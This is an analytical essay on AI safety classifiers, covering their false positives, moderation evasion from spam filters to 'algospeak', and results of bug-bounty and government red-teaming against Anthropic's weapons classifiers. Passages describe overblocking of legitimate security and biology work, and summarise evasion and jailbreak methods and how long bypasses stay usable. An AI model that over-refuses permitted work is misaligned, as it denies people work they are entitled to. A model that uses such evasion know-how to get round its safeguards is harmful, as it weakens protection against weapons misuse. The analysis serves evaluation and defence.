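Sometimes it isn't clear whether a block is a mistake. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, describes a user who wanted help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The research aimed to change how easily the virus spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic blocked the request and included it in a report on misuse, although it agreed that such work could "certainly" lead to better vaccines and treatments. If the applicant was an honest scientist, Anthropic misjudged the person but may still have been right to refuse help with the research. A developer has to decide whether blocks like this are mistakes before it can count its false positives. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the AP that companies are making such value judgments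 for all of society without democratic oversight.

Cybersecurity has a similar problem because finding a weakness is the first step in both fixing it and exploiting it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Routine programming is supposed to be exempt. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page, says users can review code and patch known problems without special permission.

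*Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026) is an engineer's account of a different experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer finished the job with an open-weight model, GLM 5.3. If the account is accurate, this was a false positive by Anthropic's own standard. In the exam test, none of the 15 computer security questions were blocked, so the cyber classifier may react more to practical work than to the topic.

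Users may also be unable to tell what set off a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* (2026) explains that the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Some wrongly blocked users are also charged, because Anthropic bills for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears. It does this to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and says that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates.

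### What verification asks of users

Anthropic's answer for security professionals is to verify who they are and then relax the classifiers. Since October 2026 its program has had three levels:

| Level | Who can apply | Permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Two days |
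| Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized attacks on systems to test them | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must also provide details such as a business registration number. All applicants must describe their planned work. For the higher levels, organizations must confirm that they run background checks and control their staff's devices, and Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. The company generally requires data retention so it can look for misuse, although organizations that already have an exemption can keep that exemption for internal work. Approved users may still have requests blocked.

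In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the program to the "know your customer" rules that make banks check account holders' identities. The engineer at techtipsy finds the demands absurd for someone protecting their own service, and points out that criminals can use open-weight models without asking anyone.

Verification makes statistical sense because it can lower the base rate of harmful conversations. If only one conversation in a million is harmful among verified users, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct at the middle threshold in the earlier example. The real share could be even lower, because security professionals' harmless work resembles attacks and should trigger more false flags. The developer can therefore relax the classifier for verified users and lose relatively little protection, provided attackers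 can't easily get approved.

Biologists have had fewer options. Anthropic has introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive biology safeguards, but in August 2026 its program with the US government to give life scientists its most capable models had only just enrolled its first participants.

### Uneven errors and how to score them

Classifiers may also make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four commercial moderation classifiers, including OpenAI's and Google's. One of their measures was demographic parity, which requires a classifier to flag content from each group at the same rate. A gap in this measure does not prove bias, because the groups may have posted different things. Conditional statistical parity partly addresses this by comparing the groups only where other relevant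 factors are the same. The researchers also made small, natural changes to the inputs to see whether the verdicts changed. They found potential gaps in fairness and robustness.

These are general moderation tools, so the results don't directly apply to classifiers for weapons or cyberattacks, but they do show why a single false-positive rate is not enough. Error rates may also differ between languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes multilingual training examples chosen to prevent this, but that choice doesn't show that the error rates are equal. A developer could check by publishing the false-positive rate for each language, using the same harmless questions in all of them.

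In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that a model that refused everything would get the top score if only refusals counted. The index draws on four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

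The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers because a determined attacker could leave them out. This is a fair way to compare what attackers can get, but it is less informative about what people experience when they use an open-weight model through a service that adds its own filter.

The index should penalize crude overblocking, since its harmless requests cover the same types of harm as its harmful ones. But by design, it initially covers harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use, so it leaves out the dual-use cases that cause much of the trouble for biologists and security staff. Its scores also don't account for the base rate of harmful requests. A model that correctly handled 99% of both harmful and harmless requests would score very well, but it would wrongly refuse about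 100,000 of the 10 million conversations in the earlier example.

### When many false positives are worth accepting

Anthropic's defence of its broad biology block is that misuse could be catastrophic, whereas a false positive usually means an answer from a weaker model. This is a reasonable argument, and a simple comparison shows what it requires. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

extra harmful conversations caught × expected harm from each > extra harmless conversations blocked × cost of each block

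In the earlier table, moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 22,500 false positives for each additional harmful conversation caught. Suppose each false positive wastes $1 of someone's time, and one harmful conversation in a million would otherwise lead to an attack that kills a million people. Each additional catch then saves one life on average for $22,500, which is cheap. Now suppose each false positive costs a researcher $100, and only one harmful conversation in 100 million would lead to such an attack. The cost rises to $225 million per life saved, and the money would probably save more people elsewhere. Nobody knows the real probability, so a developer can't choose a threshold based only on how bad the worst case would be.

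The harm a block can be expected to prevent also depends on whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give malicious users capabilities they could not find anywhere else. If an open-weight model catches up, the same block will prevent less harm but hinder honest users just as much. The comparison by Constantinides and Quick is weak evidence that one has already caught up, because a model that can summarize research on a laboratory method may still be of little help with a weapon. The benefit of the lower threshold also depends on whether it catches real attackers. If they can disguise their requests well enough to score below it, almost all the extra blocks will affect harmless users.

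An assessment of the harm done by blocking users should include the work it prevents. Some blocked users are developing vaccines, and delaying their work could increase the harm from a future outbreak, whether natural or deliberate. Giving verified researchers access helps only those who qualify and can wait to be verified.

The argument is weaker for most cyberattacks. A typical attack does far less damage than a biological weapon could, and defenders need to find the same weaknesses as attackers, often before the attackers do. While a classifier delays a repair, the system stays open to anyone who finds the flaw with another tool. An attack on a power grid or a hospital network could still kill people, so a strict threshold makes more sense for requests involving those systems than for requests from an engineer fixing a web service.

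## How people learned to evade automated moderation

A classifier's error rate is measured on a particular set of messages. Many people who notice they are being blocked change what they send, and the measured rate is then no longer a good guide to the classifier's performance. Email providers and social media platforms have dealt with this problem for more than two decades.

### The cycle of filtering and evasion

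*Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes how Facebook defended itself in 2011 against spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away their passwords). The paper divides each round of the contest between Facebook and its attackers into four phases. At first the attack runs unnoticed. Then Facebook notices it but needs time to respond, for instance to train a new model. The response works until the attackers realize their messages no longer get through. They then look for a version the filter misses, and the cycle starts again.

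Attacks succeed during the first two phases and mostly fail during the last two, so

share of time attacks succeed = (time unnoticed + time to respond) / length of the whole cycle

Suppose a platform takes 8 hours to notice and block an attack, and the attackers take 40 hours to notice the block and find a way around it. Attacks then succeed a sixth of the time. If the attackers need only 8 hours, attacks succeed half the time, even though the platform is just as fast.

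How quickly attackers adapt depends partly on how soon they learn that a message has failed. According to the news site 150sec, early attacks on spam filters were largely blind because spammers had no reliable way to tell which tactics were working. Facebook deliberately created the same uncertainty by letting suspected phishers see their own messages on the site while hiding them from the intended victims. By contrast, when a chatbot refuses a request, the user knows immediately that the attempt has failed.

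Evasion also depends on what attackers could lose with each attempt. Rewording a message takes almost no effort, but losing an account is a setback. According to Stein and colleagues, stolen accounts were more valuable to attackers than fake ones because the owner's friends trusted them, so attackers used them more carefully.

How quickly a platform can respond depends on how long it takes to retrain and install its filters. Facebook built its system so that engineers could add new models without restarting anything, and it accepted some loss of accuracy in exchange for speed. In its example, a false-positive rate of 2% today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Phishing spreads especially fast because each stolen account can send more phishing messages. Facebook's hourly graph of one attack shows that it detected the problem in hour 8,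 and the volume fell as the company returned accounts to their owners.

### A game between sender and filter

Spam also led to an early mathematical account of this contest. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat it as a game in which each side chooses its best response to the other. Their filter uses naive Bayes, the standard method for spam at the time. It learns how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, adds up the evidence from all the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The sender looks for the cheapest changes that would bring the total below the threshold, and makes them if

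cost of the changes < gain from getting the message through

Changing a message to evade a filter can also make it less effective, and a spammer gains nothing from an advertisement too garbled to sell the product.

The filter's best response is to anticipate these changes. For each message that looks harmless, it considers every spam message that a sender would have turned into this one:

P(this message | spam) = sum of P(original | spam) over all originals the sender would turn into this message

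If that probability is high enough, the filter blocks the message despite its innocent appearance.

This example shows why spammers and email providers may keep changing tactics indefinitely. Suppose a spammer gains 20 points if a message is delivered and loses 5 for disguising it. The provider gains 1 point for stopping the message and loses 1 for missing it. It can keep its old filter or use a stricter one that recognizes the disguise. The stricter filter also blocks some harmless mail, so the provider loses half a point by using it. Each cell in the table gives the spammer's points and then the provider's.

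| | Old filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spam | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| Disguised spam | 15, −1 | −5, 0.5 |

The provider does best with the old filter when senders use plain spam. But senders then gain by disguising their messages, so the provider switches to the stricter filter. Disguising messages now wastes money, so senders go back to plain spam. The provider can then return to the old filter, and the cycle repeats. If the provider tested its old filter on the previous day's plain spam, it would measure a catch rate of 100%, but that rate would fall to zero on the day senders switched to disguised messages.

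Dalvi and colleagues found nearly as large a drop in a simulation with real emails, 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated sender could add up to 20 words to each one, the filter missed all 481. A filter that accounted for the sender's changes missed only 93 and didn't block any legitimate mail. When the sender replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the filter that accounted for the changes missed 164.

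The researchers also let the first version of the game continue for many rounds, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The filter came to treat the sender's camouflage words as suspicious, so the sender stopped using them, and after a while the filter treated them as innocent again.

These results assume that each side knows the other's methods and costs. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the filter perfectly, and instead study attackers who have to learn about it. Real spammers would probably do worse than the simulated sender that got every message through. But real filters would probably recover less well too, because their designers don't know in advance which changes senders will make or how much effort they will put in.

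### Repeated tests of Perspective

Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores how toxic a comment is. Outside researchers began testing it soon after its 2017 launch, and some later reused the same examples, so we can follow part of the cycle in a real system.

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine toxic phrases from Perspective's demonstration website and made small edits that left the insults easy to read. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) repeated those edits and then tried a new kind. The table shows the range of toxicity scores for the nine phrases, with the median in brackets.

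| Version of the phrases | Score in 2017 | Score in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79–91% (86%) | 88–99% (95%) |
| With the 2017 edits | 2–20% (15%) | 38–94% (78%) |
| With the 2018 edits | – | 15–37% (35%) |

Most of the old edits no longer worked well, evidently because Google had updated the system. But the new edits brought the toxicity scores of all nine phrases below 40%, and Perspective labelled comments in that range as unlikely to seem toxic.

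Nine phrases are far too few to estimate how often evasion succeeds. The 2017 team could also see a score after every attempt, which many commenters on a real website could not. Neither test measured what would happen on a site where people also reviewed the comments. According to *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), Google advised against using the software for automated moderation because it made too many errors.

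Gröndahl and colleagues also tested how well retraining repairs a classifier, using seven hate-speech classifiers from academic research. They measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. One kind of edit cut a classifier's score from 0.70 to 0.15, and retraining on edited examples raised it to 0.69. Another kind cut the score of every classifier that read whole words to almost zero, and retraining barely helped. The same edit cut the scores of the two classifiers that read individual characters by about a quarter, and retraining fully restored them. A developer may therefore need to redesign a classifier as well as retrain it.

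Jigsaw later built a model that works from the raw bytes of a text instead of a fixed vocabulary, described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers disguised up to half of the letters in a set of comments. Every model they tested got worse as the disguise increased, though the new one held up best, and it recovered completely after training on disguised text. However, the researchers had generated the disguises from a fixed list of substitutions, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would handle tricks not on the list. The new model also initially served only ten newly added languages, while English and the other existing languages stayed on older models.

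*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective has not improved significantly since 2017, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 retest. The two may have tested different weaknesses. *Not-in-Perspective* is mainly about negation, a problem that Hosseini and colleagues had also noticed. When they added "not" to the nine phrases to turn the insults into denials, the phrases still scored between 65% and 84%. Google could have fixed many of the misspellings without fixing the negation problem.

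The matter is hard to settle now. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) criticizes Perspective API for changing without version numbers or notice, which left researchers with results they can't reproduce. The service will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Coded language

On social media, whole communities can adapt to moderation together. After Instagram banned some hashtags that promoted eating disorders, people in the pro-eating-disorder community used altered spellings. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million Instagram posts and found that such spellings became more common over time. The paper's title shows how a word can move away from its usual spelling in several steps.

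This is much better evidence than nine phrases on a demonstration site, because it comes from real users over a long period. It shows that the community kept posting and that its spelling changed, but it doesn't prove that the bans caused all of the change. Stewart and colleagues point out that distinctive language also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders, so some people may have used the new spellings to show that they belonged.

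Although altered hashtags spread, the bans may still have kept people who searched for the ordinary word from coming across the community by accident. If Instagram mainly wanted to protect people who weren't already involved, the bans could have partly worked even if every existing member learned the new spellings.

People now often call coded language of this kind "algospeak". A familiar example is "unalive" in place of "kill". Counts of such words are a poor measure of successful evasion. Some people avoid words that no filter would have blocked, which makes evasion look more common than it is, but researchers also miss codes they don't recognize.

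A public code has to be understood by strangers, and once it is popular enough for that, moderators can learn it too. A chatbot user doesn't have this problem because only the protected model has to decode the message, so the user can invent a new code for each conversation.

### From content to behaviour

Facebook's engineers concluded that a filter should rely on the signals that are hardest for attackers to change, rather than those that most improve accuracy on existing data, which is the usual choice in machine learning. The words in a message may predict spam very well today, but a spammer can replace them in minutes.

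Stein and colleagues describe phishers who, several years before their paper, sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts. When Facebook filtered these messages, the phishers disguised the text and varied the channels they used. Facebook then added other signals, including users' spam reports, the senders' IP addresses and the disguises themselves, since ordinary users rarely write that way. The phishers had to send their traffic through networks of hijacked computers to get around the address checks. Gröndahl and colleagues likewise note that their edits would not defeat methods based on user behaviour.

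Behavioural signals also have gaps. Malicious software on someone's computer uses the same internet address as the computer's owner, so the address can't be used to tell their activity apart. Facebook found that user reports worked best in that case. But attackers could file false reports, so the company limited how many each person could make and considered their record.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, still relies heavily on this approach. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) explains that the company removes covert influence operations for using false identities to mislead people, whatever they post. Meta's *Security* page says it takes down a whole network of accounts at once rather than piecemeal, so that the operators can't carry on with the rest.

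Moderating by content alone may not be enough. In one recent case, scammers used more than 500,000 accounts and Pages to post AI-generated religious pictures, celebrity images and political messages, then told people who responded that they had won a prize. Users often took the posts for ordinary junk, so many may never have reported them. The network stood out because its posts contained coded strings, apparently for tracking the campaign, and a small number of devices controlled a very large number of accounts.

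In another case, Meta disabled about 575,000 accounts, mostly created in Pakistan, that had done little or nothing since registration. It believes someone was storing them so that scammers could later use accounts that looked old and legitimate. Meta found them partly through their names, which software seemed to have assembled in combinations that a Hindi speaker would be very unlikely to use. A platform that has moved to behavioural signals therefore still needs to examine text, because accounts like these show almost no behaviour.

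Meta's results suggest that this work makes attacks harder without ending them. User reports fell by more than 80% for the celebrities whom scammers impersonated most often. But scammers increasingly posed as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers instead, so the drop overstates the fall in impersonation as a whole. A Russian influence campaign known as Doppelganger has continued despite years of removals. Meta says it typically blocks the campaign's ads before anyone sees them. In early 2026 the campaign stopped for more than a month, then returned with ads aimed at Hungary before its election. The people behind it have also started smaller campaigns. One had 21 accounts and Pages, and the Pages had only about 1,300 followers.

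These are Meta's own figures, and we can't tell from the number of accounts it removes how many it misses. Still, we would expect attackers to reach small audiences and rebuild repeatedly if the defences were making their work harder. Meta doesn't claim more than that, and writes that disruption "rarely eliminates" threats.

This success may not carry over fully to AI misuse. Scams and influence operations usually need many accounts, and accounts under common control tend to leave shared traces. Someone looking for help with a weapon may need only one account and may use it much as a student or researcher would. AI developers can still watch for suspicious accounts but would have fewer links between accounts to follow.

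### Why email is still usable

Spammers have been adapting to filters since at least the early 2000s, but people still use email, probably mainly because a filter can make spam unprofitable without stopping every message. Suppose a spammer pays $100 to send a million messages, and each one that arrives earns an average of $0.0005. The campaign brings in $500 if nothing is filtered, but if a filter blocks 90% of the messages, it brings in only $50 and loses $50. The spammer can try a new disguise, but the disguise has to earn back its cost before the provider learns to block it.

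Email providers also benefit from seeing the same spam campaign many times. When some users mark a message as spam, the provider can block similar messages to everyone else. The filter improves quickly, with little harm to the first recipients. AI developers can't count on this process to stop people from using AI to build weapons, because real attempts are so rare.

Spam filters can also miss some messages without doing much harm. Dalvi and colleagues describe letting a single spam message through as relatively insignificant, but say that losing a legitimate email could be disastrous. In their experiments, they treated blocking a legitimate message as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as missing spam. For a classifier meant to block help with biological weapons, missing a harmful request may be worse than blocking a legitimate one.

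A spam filter that misses 1% of spam works well, but a weapons classifier that misses 1% of attempts would give someone who tries 100 times about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts are independent. One answer may not be enough to build a weapon, and real attempts are not independent. An attacker can learn from each failure, which could make later attempts more likely to succeed.

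## How AI classifiers hold up against persistent attackers

Much of the public evidence about determined attacks on AI classifiers comes from Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find weaknesses. Participants can try for days or weeks, and they change their approach when an attack fails.

### Two tests from early 2025

In the first test, Sharma and colleagues gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody succeeded. But they were attacking the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter that blocks so much can stop attacks more easily.

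In the automated test of an improved version that refused far fewer requests, classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The 10,000 computer-generated prompts included many of the best attacks known at the time and some aimed at classifiers, but the list was fixed, so the test didn't measure how well classifiers hold up against attackers who adapt after being blocked. A person who sent all 10,000 prompts would have about 440 successes to study and build on.

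Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded model from February 3 to 10, 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question without a method general enough to count as universal, but that would still have been enough for an attacker who needed only those eight answers.

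Sharma and colleagues point out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated suspicious users and repaired weaknesses. However, participants had only a week, while a real attacker could keep trying for months, and Anthropic did not announce the prizes until the third day.

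### The successor system

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four classifier designs, the last of which combines a probe and a classifier. Red-teamers again tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers called a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

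| Design | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

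In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final design, which took 30 hours to find. Its rate was the lowest of the four designs, but one vulnerability is very little evidence for a ranking. At the cascade's rate, we would expect about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is almost no evidence about which of the two is stronger. Even at the oldest design's rate, testers would find at most one about 12% of the time, if attempts were independent.

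The evidence is better for the three newer designs as a group. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old design's rate. The comparison still isn't perfectly controlled, because Anthropic changed the questions and the payment terms between some of the tests.

Attacks that get past a classifier may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the oldest design. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. Given the difference between the two, the researchers warned that attackers could probably develop jailbreaks that do less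 damage to the answers.

### What zero successes proves

A test with no successes puts a limit on how often attacks succeed, but the limit may be higher than people expect. Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes, we set this chance to 5%:

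(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If we count each of the 183 participants in the first test as one attempt, the limit is 3/183, or about 1.6%. So the test can't rule out that about 16 in every 1,000 similar people would find a universal jailbreak in the same two months.

This also makes the result of the later public demonstration less surprising. One of its 339 participants (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak. If the prototype had been equally easy to break, there would still have been about a 58% chance that all 183 people in the first test would fail.

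Counting hours or messages instead of people makes the limits look much stricter. No successes in 3,000 hours gives a limit of one success per 1,000 hours, and no jailbreak on all eight questions in 198,000 attempts gives a limit of one per 66,000 attempts. But these calculations depend more heavily on the hours or attempts being independent of each other. A hundred messages from one person may all be variations on the same bad idea, which makes them closer to one attempt than to a hundred.

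A more serious problem is that attackers can improve with practice. Suppose nobody can break a classifier in their first 20 hours, but each hour after that brings a 10% chance of success. If 183 people try for 16 hours each, all of them will fail. The rule of three would then put the success rate at no more than about one per 1,000 hours, so someone who worked for 40 hours would seem to have at most a 4% chance. Their real chance would be 88%, because success only becomes possible after 20 hours and everyone in the test stopped before then.

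The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Participants averaged about 16 hours in the first test and 11 in the public demonstration. In the later tests, testers estimated that the four jailbreaks that fully defeated the oldest design took an average of 27 hours to find. The one that fully defeated the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Some people in the 2025 tests surely worked much longer than the average, but most of the total hours could have come from people who stopped before they had learned enough.

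Attackers can also copy each other's jailbreaks. Once somebody publishes one that works, people who would never have found it themselves may see their chance of success rise from almost zero to almost 100%. After that, how long the jailbreak keeps working matters more than how hard it was to find.

### How long a jailbreak stays usable

In 2025 Anthropic predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would generally be publicly available for at most one day in every five to ten, which is 10% to 20% of the time. We can work out what such a prediction requires:

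share of time exposed = repair time / (time until the next jailbreak + repair time)

If a jailbreak is found 60 days after the last repair and the new repair takes 10 days, the system is exposed for 10 days out of 70, or 14% of the time. The table shows how this percentage changes with slower repairs or rarer jailbreaks.

| Repair time | Next jailbreak after 60 days | Next jailbreak after 180 days |
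|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5% | 2% |
| 10 days | 14% | 5% |
| 30 days | 33% | 14% |

As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak against its classifiers, but it had been slow to fix the ones that testers found privately and had not finished fixing the most recent. If it were as slow to fix a public jailbreak, attackers would have longer to use it.

The rule of three also applies to periods of time, so nine months without a known public jailbreak, though encouraging, is still compatible with an average of one every three months. With 10-day repairs, that rate would leave the system exposed about 10% of the time. The record is consistent with Anthropic's prediction, but it is too short to show that the real figure is much lower.

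The prediction also leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep secret. The system is exposed to these from the moment an attacker finds them, which may be long before the developer does. If an attacker finds one 60 days after the last repair and uses it unnoticed for 30 days, and the developer then takes 10 days to repair it, the system is exposed for 40 days out of 100. Anthropic argues that many of the jailbreaks it knows exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a repair may also block some it hasn't discovered. That seems plausible, but it is hard to check without knowing the undiscovered jailbreaks.

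A percentage can also understate how useful exposure is to an attacker. With 10 days of exposure in every 70, someone willing to wait a year would have about five chances to ask questions. The wait between chances would frustrate a person who needs advice every week while working in a laboratory, but it would matter much less to someone who could save up questions and get a complete plan in one session.

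In June 2026, Anthropic faced a public dispute about a bypass that concerned cyberattacks rather than biological weapons. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, an article by the security company F5, reports that Amazon researchers described a way to make Claude Fable 5 write code that exploits security flaws. Three days after the model's release on June 9, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model worldwide for 18 days. It retrained the classifier and blocked the technique before the model returned on July 1.

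The formula assumes that attackers can use the jailbreak during the repair period, but here the company removed the exposure by suspending the product. That may be the right choice for a very dangerous weakness, but a developer can't do it often and keep its customers. We also can't infer that the repair took 18 days, because a government order led to the suspension.

This may not have been a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed the White House's report on the case, told The Atlantic that it was "the model working as intended" for defensive work (quoted in Willison, 2026). The disagreement reflects the dual-use problem in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework* acknowledges that there is no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and the company has opened a separate bounty program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Until people agree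 on what counts as a cyber jailbreak, comparing different companies' tallies won't be very meaningful.

### Who finds the weaknesses

Anthropic's standing bounty program for biology averaged more than 100 active participants a month from May 2025 to February 2026, and it paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. It also pays less for jailbreaks that work on only some of the eight test questions, to encourage people to report partial successes. Participants get free access to a guarded model on which Anthropic can watch their attempts and train its classifiers.

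Government testers seem to be better at finding new jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has evaluated advanced AI systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. After reading Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the blogger thezvi concluded that UK AISI was much better at this than the company's other channels, but doubted that it was anywhere near the limit of what attackers could find.

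The testers' working conditions, as well as their skill, probably explain much of the difference. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that testers from the institute and its American counterpart had repeated access to the company's systems. They could also see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close. They built software that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

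An ordinary attacker wouldn't see the classifier's scores and would risk losing an account with each suspicious attempt. But automated search is likely to become easier for everyone. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that an AI model could produce harmful content that passed a safety screen if given enough attempts.

Anthropic's own testers may not yet be as productive as the bounty participants. One of the company's goals, which thezvi quotes from the August report, is for its internal red-teaming to find potential jailbreaks better than all of those participants combined. Meeting this goal would also help with repair times, since a developer that finds a weakness itself can start fixing it before any outsider knows about it. It would be less impressive if the bounty participants are well behind UK AISI.

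The cascade of two classifiers is the clearest example of how much results depend on who does the testing. In 569,000 attempts, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

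### Strong classifiers or limited searching?

In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested four models under identical conditions to measure what it would cost to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the same testers broke two leading models so cheaply, their failure against the other two is good evidence of stronger safeguards rather than a lack of effort. The test doesn't show what would happen with a much larger budget.

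Franco (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. An automated system made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three AI models checked each apparent success. Franco concluded that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because Franco tested whole models rather than classifiers alone, and the requests covered ten broad categories of harm, many of which probably fall outside the few areas where Anthropic blocks most strictly. Franco's finding is a good reason not to assume that a model that resists questions about weapons will resist all other harmful requests.

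Low pay is one sign that people have done only limited searching for ways around the strictest safeguards. Anthropic paid participants in its public demonstration $55,000 in total for 3,700 hours of work, or about $15 an hour. That is far less than a skilled security researcher can earn elsewhere, though many participants presumably enjoyed the challenge or wanted the recognition. A criminal group or a government that badly wanted a jailbreak could pay for much more expert time. Anthropic recognizes this problem and watches black markets for signs that a universal jailbreak is worth more than its bounty.

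Real misuse provides only weak evidence so far of how well classifiers hold up. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026, and all of them involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos. But Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that period, and the report can't include successful attacks that the company didn't notice.

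The most experienced experts have always got through eventually. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about universal jailbreaks, reports a 100% success rate across the advanced models tested, although dedicated work by developers had made the attacks significantly harder. This fits the rest of the evidence. The best classifiers seem to have turned a universal jailbreak from something anyone can look up into something that takes a skilled person days of work, and sometimes special tools. This should stop most people who might want help with a weapon, since few are expert jailbreakers. It gives much less protection against a well-funded group, or anyone who gets a working method from an expert.

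Developers could make this judgment easier by publishing how many hours the best outside testers needed to break each new version of a classifier and how long each repair took. If UK AISI's testers needed 50 hours last year and 500 this year, even with better tools, that would be strong evidence of progress. A longer list of bounty participants who found nothing would be much weaker evidence.

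## Harms a classifier is not built to see

The tests in the previous section measured how hard it is to get answers to questions the classifier is supposed to block. A classifier can also miss harm because its training data contained nothing like it, because the harm builds up over many messages that each look innocent, or because a request is harmful only because of what the user plans to do. Red-teamers who keep trying the same eight forbidden questions are unlikely to find any of these gaps.

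### The Christchurch livestream

On March 15, 2019, a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and used Facebook Live to broadcast about 17 minutes of the attack. Facebook's software did not flag the video. Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*, which draws on an internal document disclosed by a whistleblower, reports that the video scored relatively low on the company's classifier for graphic violence.

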